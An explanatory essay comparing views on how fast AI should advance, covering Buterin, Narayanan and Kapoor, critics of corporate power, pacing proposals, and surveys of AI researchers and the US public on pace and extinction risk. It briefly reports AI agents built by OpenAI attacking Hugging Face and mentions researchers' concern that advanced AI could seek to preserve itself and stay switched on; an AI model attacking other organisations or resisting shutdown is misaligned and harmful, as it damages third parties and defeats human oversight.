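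Recent reports of Buterin's views seem to conflict. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reports that he thinks trying to slow AI is hopeless. Six days later, Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported that he supported a slowdown in the race to build data centers. Both positions are compatible with his 2025 essay, in which he argued that slowing technology can work for a while in some areas but not forever.

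Buterin is clearer about who should not decide. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a plan in which the more careful companies race ahead, use their lead to make their models safe, and release them only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replies that the plan is in practice the same as the nationalist plan to win the race, because both groups think they are the good guys and should therefore accelerate. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he would rather rely on open models, distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and international oversight. Open models fit this list awkwardly because they keep any one company from controlling AI but also give attackers the same tools as everyone else.

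### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with both camps about how quickly AI will change society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both changed almost everything. They treat the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products as separate stages, each with its own speed limit, so a better model does not immediately improve hospitals. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

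Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They expect that people will remain in control of AI and that controlling it will become a growing part of many jobs. To address catastrophic risk, they favor resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because the main dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality. For example, a law that let only a few licensed companies train powerful models would make those companies richer.

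Their position has since changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to study it at their new research organization, STABL. They still think that how quickly people and organizations change will determine how quickly AI has its effects.

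The "missing quadrant" is the part of a two-axis chart for people who take seriously both AI's potential and the obstacles between a capable model and a changed society. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people do. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but not the obstacles. The same is true of some of the industry's fiercest critics, who rely on slowing the models to keep society safe. Other people see the obstacles clearly but want to keep existing institutions as they are.

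Kapoor and colleagues give an example from medicine. An enthusiast says superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a skeptic replies that clinical trials take years. They agree with the skeptic but then ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations. On this view, reforming drug regulation may save more lives than speeding up the next model.

If they are right, delaying AI would also do less harm than accelerationists think. In the break-even formula, f is the share of deaths that AI would prevent during the delay. If the risk is 10% and f is 0.1 instead of 1, a one-year delay needs to lower the risk by only about 0.07 percentage points to break even. Someone who expects slow benefits therefore has less reason to oppose a slowdown, although someone who also expects little danger has less reason to want one. Kapoor and colleagues accept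 that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to people making preservation of the status quo a goal in itself, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

The weak point is that the obstacles do not slow everyone equally. A hospital needs approval, training and money before it can use a new AI system, but someone attacking the hospital needs none of these. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to wait for an institution to adopt them. Resilience is a reasonable answer, but institutions have to build it, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves argue that institutions move slowly.

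AI companies may also be an exception to the theory, because they can use a new model in their own research without waiting for regulators or customers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones, such as deciding which research question is worth pursuing. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Buterin observes that AI went from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in two years. That shows how fast AI is improving, but it does little to show whether the gap is closing, because a computer can check a proof. METR's evidence that AI has sped up Anthropic's research doesn't settle that question either, since AI can help human researchers a great deal without being able to replace them.

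The view has attracted support, including from the University College London team that recently surveyed AI researchers. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the pseudonymous oliviahelens suspects that the view is popular mainly because people, oliviahelens included, would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but the view could still be correct.

### Critics of corporate power and present harms

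The technology writer Molly White thinks the argument between accelerationists and safety advocates benefits the industry whichever side wins. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, written after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman in 2023, White argues that e/acc and effective altruism both assume superhuman AI will arrive soon. Whether people expect it to kill everyone or cure every disease, she says, they pay less attention to "ghost labor" (the hidden work of people who label data and check outputs), biased algorithms and the loss of artists' rights.

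Other critics reject the terms of the debate. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Bender (2026) argues that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The label covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate text and purportedly identify criminals from photographs of their faces. Grouping these programs helps companies sell them, because success in predicting protein shapes makes the others seem more capable. If she is right, "how fast should AI advance?" is badly formed, because someone could want faster work on protein prediction and a ban on programs that purportedly identify criminals.

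This objection was stronger when each of these tasks needed its own program. The dispute over pacing is about a few companies' general-purpose models, which write software, prove theorems and carry out cyberattacks. People can still ask how quickly those models should improve, even if "AI" is a vague term.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the dispute to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's stories about a sudden leap to superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the debate. Smith (2026), an economics writer and fan of Vinge, also doubts in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that people concerned with safety should focus so much on whether such a leap is near. But an idea's origin is weak evidence against it, since novelists also imagined trips to the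 Moon long before engineers made them possible.

Concerns about who gains power from AI do not depend on whether superintelligence is possible. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues warned that pursuing machines that outperform people concentrates resources and decisions in an engineering elite. They prefer systems that help people work and create together. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a related case about what researchers should aim for and points out that scholars dispute what "intelligence" and "generality" mean.

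These critics mostly want to restrain companies and particular uses of AI, rather than the general speed of progress. Karpf wants public authorities to impose the restraints. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that the agency could already be much more aggressive in enforcing rules and holding AI companies liable for harm.

Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, complains that the American left has ceded the debate to the right by mocking and ignoring AI. This is a fair criticism of people who deny that the models can do much, but it does not apply to the argument about corporate power, which gets stronger as the models improve. The line between present and future harms has also become less clear since 2023. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, one company's product harmed another company in a way that safety researchers had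 predicted for years.

### Pacing as a way to go faster

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) sums up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This adapts a military saying that careful movements waste less time than hurried ones.

Careful AI companies could make more progress in the long run than reckless ones, for example if reckless development caused an accident and governments responded with a long ban. Suppose that companies going at full speed have a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that stops all development for five years. Each year of work then leads to half a year of stoppage on average, so over the long run they advance at about 67% of full speed. If working at 80% of full speed cut the yearly chance of an accident to 2%, they would average about 73%.

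These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the length of the ban. If the ban lasted only one year, the hasty companies would average 91% and the careful ones 78%. Accelerationists should reject the argument if they expect governments to forgive accidents quickly, but take it seriously if they think accidents could set back AI as they did nuclear power.

Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, suggests that frontier AI companies may be sincere about pacing but would also benefit from it strategically, because it would give them time to reduce the "overhangs" that rapid progress creates. One overhang is the gap between what models can do and what customers have learned to do with them.

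In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy analyst Leicht (2026) defines pacing as choosing a speed of development, which could be higher when security and institutions are ready and lower when they are not. An accelerationist could accept this definition. Leicht also thinks a full pause would be a blunder, because development might later resume in worse conditions. But he says nobody yet knows how pacing would work in practice. Until somebody specifies what would trigger a return to full speed, accelerationists have reason to suspect the lower speed will become permanent.

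### The positions compared

| Position | How transformative will AI be? | Should its pace be restrained? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists such as Andreessen | Very | No |
| Amodei | Very, within years | Yes, by pacing |
| Lifland | Very, within years | Yes, by a pause as soon as possible |
| Buterin | Possibly more than any earlier technology | Selectively, with a worldwide brake for emergencies |
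| Kapoor and colleagues | Very, but gradually | Only to buy time; resilience matters more |
| Critics such as White and Bender | Less than the companies claim | Restrain companies and harmful uses instead |
| Rao | Enough to be worth speeding up | Yes, in order to go faster |

The table puts Amodei and Rao close together, although they could disagree once caution no longer saved as much time as it took. It also doesn't show how confident people are. Buterin gives his latest views with "medium confidence" and thinks anyone more certain about where AI is heading is "totally crazy", while Narayanan and Kapoor offered their 2025 forecast as a median outcome.

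The biggest question left out by the division into two camps is who should make decisions about AI. Lifland and Amodei disagree about how far to slow down, but both would give governments the power to block dangerous models. Buterin shares much of their fear of superintelligence, but he worries about any small group having that much control, and on this he is closer to the critics of corporate power.

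People whose views are far apart can also support the same law. Sacks, who opposes Amodei's plan, wants product liability to discipline AI companies. Buterin prefers liability because it does not require predicting which models will be dangerous. Karpf wants regulators to use it against companies he does not trust to regulate themselves.

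## What surveys of AI researchers show

Executives, investors and writers do most of the public arguing about the pace of AI, but surveys have reached thousands of AI researchers, and few of them fit neatly into either camp. In a 2023 survey, almost as many wanted AI to advance more slowly as wanted it to advance faster. Most expected AI to do more good than harm but also saw some chance of a catastrophe. In a later survey, very few researchers named such a catastrophe as their greatest worry.

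### Who took part and when

The most direct question about pace comes from a survey that the research project AI Impacts ran in October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses. To keep the survey short, they put most questions to only a random subset of respondents. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on a 2024 repeat of the survey, sums up respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

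*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a University College London survey of researchers' worries rather than their predictions. The team invited nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers to take part between June 20 and July 22, 2024, and analyzed 4,260 responses.

All these surveys were carried out before the speed-up of 2026. The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys roughly once a month. The institute asked the panel about AGI and catastrophic risk between April and June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But most of LEAP's experts are not AI researchers. Of the 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the other 157 were economists or worked at policy think tanks.

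### The pace researchers prefer

Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". They told respondents to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally".

| Preferred pace, compared with October 2023 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
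| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 38.4% wanted faster progress and 34.7% wanted slower progress. Only about one in five wanted a large change, and three times as many wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower progress.

Respondents had to assume that all projects would change speed together. This removes competition with China as a reason to oppose a slowdown, since nobody falls behind if everyone slows down equally. A researcher who would oppose an American slowdown could still choose "somewhat slower." The results therefore probably overstate researchers' support for a slowdown that one country could impose alone.

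The answers are also relative to the speed of AI progress in 2023, which has since increased. On METR's measure, the length of task that models can complete now doubles about twice as fast as METR originally estimated. Researchers who wanted the 2023 speed and still want it would have to ask for a slowdown today. Respondents who wanted that speed or slower progress made up 61.6% of the total. Some of them will have changed their minds, perhaps because they have seen more of the benefits or got used to the pace, but the 2023 result does not show that most researchers are content with the pace of 2026.

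A much smaller survey found a similar split. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when people should build AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of these, 23% said as fast as possible, 28% said soon but not as fast as possible, 42% said "eventually, but not soon", and 7% said never. Among people in industry, 36% wanted AGI as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics, but only 18 participants worked in industry, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Three quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually" and none chose "never". There were only ten of them, but their answers are consistent with the view that most safety advocates want AGI to be built, but later.

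O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits and 23% prioritized the direct pursuit of AGI. This result is weak evidence that most respondents want slower development, because most accelerationists also think the balance of risks and benefits is acceptable and would see no need to choose between the two.

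### Why some researchers want more speed

Field's results suggest that many researchers who want faster AI want it because they do not believe it poses a serious danger, rather than because they think its benefits justify the danger. Participants who thought future AI systems would be "tools without their own goals or drives" tended to want AGI sooner. They also tended to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving system and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Participants who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself wanted to wait longer.

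If this pattern holds more widely, much of the support for speed among researchers has little to do with the strong accelerationist case, which accepts that AI will be enormously powerful. Some of these researchers may doubt that it will be. Only 27% of Field's participants thought existing methods could produce AGI, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest did neither. Those who considered it inevitable were significantly more likely to agree that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". This seems to contrast with Field's survey, where the people who wanted fast development tended to see AI as an ordinary tool.

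The two results are compatible, because believing that AGI will come is different from believing that it will be hard to control. Someone who expects a very capable tool has good reason to want it soon. Believers in O'Donovan's survey were also more likely than nonbelievers to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% versus 1%), and much less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). Expecting AGI seems to increase both hope and fear. This fits Cotra's observation that people on both sides now expect AGI fairly soon. Some researchers who believe AGI is inevitable may also see less reason to delay it, since waiting would not prevent it. A safety advocate would reply that waiting could still leave people better prepared when it arrives.

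Field concludes that safety advocates should explain their basic concepts better, because the least concerned participants were also the least familiar with the vocabulary of AI safety. Among all participants, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same intermediate things, such as staying switched on. But worried people may read more about the subject because they are worried, in which case teaching the vocabulary to unworried people might not change their minds. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers from a single fellowship program, so their answers are weak evidence of how knowledge of the subject affects people in general.

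### How likely they think a catastrophe is

Grace and colleagues used three versions of a question about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw only one.

| Cause or period in the question | Responses | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
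| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the version, 41% to 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

The middle row is a reason for caution. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be the more likely of the two, yet its median estimate was twice as high. The same two questions had medians of 5% and 10% in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The second question probably brings a specific story to mind, and a specific story feels more likely than a general category that includes it.

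Other research suggests that the format of the question matters even more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave much lower answers. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but the 5% figure is still not a measurement of the risk. It is better evidence that many people in the field take the possibility seriously. Grace argues this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that people have often said nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

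The break-even formula depends mainly on how much a delay lowers the risk, so even a perfect estimate of the risk itself would not settle how fast AI should advance.

The LEAP panel's answers are more relevant to the dispute because they compare slow AI progress with rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and the median expert gave a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. In the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and the median was 5%. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both explained the difference by saying that rapid progress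 leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

A fall in risk from 5% to 1% would justify a delay of about five years if the catastrophe killed everyone, even if AI could have prevented every death during the delay. If the catastrophe killed only one person in ten, the same fall would justify a delay of about six months. The slow scenario might well involve waiting longer than that, so the panel's answers do not clearly favor either camp. They also do not show that slowing AI down would reduce the risk, because a world in which AI turned out to be hard to improve would differ in other ways from one in which governments held it back.

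### What worries them most

Researchers are more hopeful about AI than the extinction figures might suggest. In O'Donovan's survey, 87% said AI's benefits outweigh or roughly equal its risks, and 9% said the risks are greater. In Grace's survey, 68% thought good outcomes for humanity were more likely than bad ones if AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But nearly half of that 68% also saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

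According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists for *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* and used a statistical method to group them by how large they think AI's risks and benefits are. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, was "ambivalent", meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. People who know more about AI seem to expect more benefit from it, and often more harm too.

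O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%.

In the summer of 2024, speed was the greatest worry of only 1.6% of respondents, or about 60 people, and another 1.0% worried that progress might slow down. Even the answer that O'Donovan and colleagues quote to illustrate concern about speed is partly about how fast industry is adopting AI. Some of the more common worries, such as job losses and poor regulation, could still get worse if AI advanced faster.

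The 3.4% figure depends on how finely the team divided the answers. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. A safety advocate would count all three as parts of one concern, that people could lose control of AI. Because one answer can belong to several categories, the three together cover between 4.0% of the answers, if they overlap completely, and 8.4%, if they do not overlap at all. At 8.4%, the combined concern would rank fourth, just behind misinformation.

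The headline that only 3% of respondents prioritize existential risk somewhat understates concern about losing control of AI, because it leaves out related categories. But a fair comparison would also merge the categories about how people use AI. O'Donovan and colleagues combined malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. Even a more generous count of concern about losing control would fall well below that.

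### Why 3% and 5% do not conflict

The surveys are compatible, because how likely researchers think extinction is differs from whether it is their top concern. Someone can believe that there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity and, like most of those surveyed, put a different worry first. They might name misinformation, for example, because it is already here.

The surveys mostly agree when they ask similar questions, and Grace's respondents gave similar priorities when asked about 11 possible problems over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%.

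A 5% chance of losing eight billion people equals an expected 400 million deaths. Anyone who believed that estimate and ranked worries by expected deaths would put extinction first. Few researchers did, so many of them may not really mean 5%, or may think the danger is too distant to worry about yet. They may also rank their worries by how often they think about them. An open question tends to measure what comes to mind most easily, while a question that mentions extinction measures the opinion people give when asked about it. These are different things to measure, and neither is more honest than the other. A report that quotes only one of the results will make researchers seem either alarmed or unconcerned.

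### Company and academic researchers

Surveys with thousands of respondents provide little information about why people hold their views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were in academia.

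Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because they thought it would make every other danger arrive sooner. Many also feared that regulators and institutions could not keep up. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves.

These respondents were unusually interested in the subject, since the team approached people who had written about self-improving AI or attended relevant workshops, then asked them to suggest others. AI researchers in general seem less sure. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that if AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022.

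In the interviews, most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path from today's coding assistants to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles, such as teaching a model to tell a brilliant idea from a mediocre one. Company researchers regularly discussed these scenarios at work, with their managers' encouragement. One PhD student said that raising them in academia risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

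Each group had an explanation for the other's views. A former researcher at a frontier AI company said that people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Skeptics replied that the companies attract believers and need to impress investors. Both explanations could be true, and 25 interviews cannot show which matters more. METR later assessed Anthropic and found that AI was already speeding up AI research, which supports the company researchers on that point. But academics cannot inspect most of the data behind the assessment. This problem may get worse, because half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep their best research models for internal use.

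The participants disagreed about "red lines", which are limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments if AI crosses them. One objection was that the more precisely a rule defines the limit, the less closely the limit matches the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, a test score is easy to check, but a model could exceed the allowed score and be harmless. Almost all the participants favored greater transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. They would probably support the evaluators in Amodei's plan more readily than the power to block models that pass certain thresholds.

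### The quarrel over how to ask

The two largest surveys come from teams that distrust each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that the organization behind Grace's survey focuses on existential risk.

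The first complaint is only partly fair. Grace and colleagues report a very wide range of answers and warn that AI researchers have no particular skill at forecasting. But headlines do reduce that range to one number, and asking respondents about extinction suggests to them that the question is a sensible one.

AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the University College London survey had a lower response rate, reported no effort to measure how respondents differed from people who did not respond, and excluded a fifth of the completed responses. It also objects that the choice of whom to invite was not transparent. O'Donovan and colleagues largely answer that last point in their 2026 paper, which explains that they randomly selected authors from a list of papers in four areas of computer science.

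The response rates are hard to compare directly because the teams count differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analyzed amount to 4.3% of the people they invited. Grace's survey had a 15% response rate, and nearly all of those people finished. Both rates are low, though AI Impacts notes that surveys with such large invitation lists usually get about 10%.

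A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't respond think differently from those who do. In a comment on Grace's forum post about the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the reader lilly suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks may not have bothered to open the survey. AI Impacts has some good answers. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Most tellingly, people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median risk of 5%, so safety enthusiasts cannot have produced that figure on their own.

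AI Impacts offers no equally detailed defense of the answers about pace. "Faster" led "slower" by less than four percentage points, and a small difference between those who replied and those who did not could reverse that order. The survey is better evidence that both views are common than that either is more popular.

The most important gap in these surveys concerns the people who build frontier models. In Grace's survey, researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. In O'Donovan's, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and the remaining 23% included government staff as well as people in industry. Industry also includes thousands of companies with no frontier model. The gap may not matter much for estimates of extinction risk, since Grace's respondents in industry and academia both gave a median of 5%. It could matter more for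 views on pace. People in industry were keener on speed in Field's small sample, and if that is true more widely, the surveys understate support for speed among those who build AI. Not all company staff want to go faster, since more than 1,100 of them signed a statement in July 2026 supporting tools to pace AI. But the signatories chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of their colleagues.

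The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported that the average expert on its LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would later say that AI's progress most closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate would still answer 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to describe it as rapid. The institute has since corrected its report.

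### Forecasts that were too slow

Researchers' opinions about pace depend partly on how soon they expect powerful AI, and they have often expected advances later than they came. In 2023, Grace's respondents thought it would take about 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics without human help, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because Alpöge guided Claude's approach, the proof does not strictly meet the survey's condition that AI work without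 human help, but it came 24 years before the date by which respondents gave AI an even chance.

The LEAP panel has made similar errors over much shorter periods. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of the problems in one version of the set.

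In spring 2026, experts predicted how long a software task a model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR reported a Claude model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI, reached the same conclusion in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, after scoring 18 months of forecasts. AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but were still too low. He expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models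 had reached 94% by September.

This was not true of every forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews predictions for 2025 and finds that forecasters as a group were about right on test scores, but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. Perhaps forecasters understood the old pace but missed the acceleration, which would explain why their errors look worse in 2026.

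Experts have been revising their views, but not very far. In Grace's 2022 survey, respondents saw an even chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047. Other respondents in the 2023 survey were asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, and their date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so much of that 69-year gap must come from the wording. In 2026, the median LEAP expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement, if it came, in about 2050. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Part of the difference comes from LEAP's much stricter definition, which requires AGI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost.

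The experts' mistakes about dates don't mean their risk estimates are wrong. But the LEAP panel believes rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare. An expert who agrees should raise their estimate of the risk if they learn that AI is arriving sooner than expected.

It is less clear how the same news would affect researchers' preferences. Those who told Field that AGI was too far away to worry about might want more caution if they came to expect it within a few years. But in O'Donovan's survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to want AI as quickly as possible.

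## What opinion polls of the public show

AI researchers are split over whether AI should advance faster or slower, but few Americans want it to advance faster. In a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The center interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

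This is one of the more reliable polls on the subject. AP-NORC drew its sample from a panel that its pollsters recruit at random, so the result depends less on who likes to volunteer for surveys. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, far smaller than the lead. The answers are harder to interpret, because someone who says AI is developing too fast might want governments to halt the training of new models, or might only want their employer to adopt chatbots less eagerly.

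### How wording changes the answer

Other pollsters also asked about the pace of AI that month, but worded their questions differently. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll that the firm Public First ran for Politico. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Quinnipiac University published its results at the end of the month in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

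| Poll (September 2026) | Choice offered | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly | Labow |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 17–20, 1,277 adults | Slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad | Reuters |
| Politico/Public First, September 13–15, 2,064 adults | AI is "good enough" and development should pause, or it should continue because of its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue | Anadolu Agency |
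| Quinnipiac, released September 30, US adults | Four options for what AI companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University |

Support for a pause depends heavily on what else people can choose. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, polled 2,000 adults and found just under two-thirds in favor of stopping immediately until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Support was 48% when Politico offered continuing as the alternative, and 30% when Quinnipiac also let people choose to slow down. Many people apparently prefer a pause to full speed but would rather have something in between. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Amodei can therefore claim more public support for pacing than Christiano can for a pause, although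 people who chose "slow down" did not say how much slower.

Caution looks even more popular when pollsters describe it attractively. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted speed even if it led to mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which about eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over rapid advances that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China. In a 2025 Gallup poll, about 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and 9% put speed first.

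These questions at least mention a downside of going slowly. But few people will choose an answer that accepts mistakes, and an accelerationist could sincerely choose "careful" while believing that companies are already careful enough. A fairer question gives the best reason for each side. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) reports a January 2024 poll that did this, telling people that faster AI could improve their lives and enrich the economy but that it also posed safety risks. In that poll, 47% leaned towards slowing down, 24% leaned towards speeding up and 29% took neither side. Support for caution was lower than in the earlier questions, but still about twice the support for speed.

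Asking people whether they agree with a statement can produce support for opposite views. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% agreed with both. They may well be right, since a technology can have both kinds.

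### How many people expect a catastrophe

In 2026 polls, the share of respondents who saw AI as a threat to human survival ranged from 27% to 73%, depending on the question. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. Another 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a lower figure from The Argument magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.

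The three results can all be true. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the median among AI researchers, has good reason to be very concerned and might call the risk moderate, but would not call extinction likely. Only about a quarter of voters seem to expect AI to end humanity, so Landymore's headline that most Americans are "terrified" goes too far.

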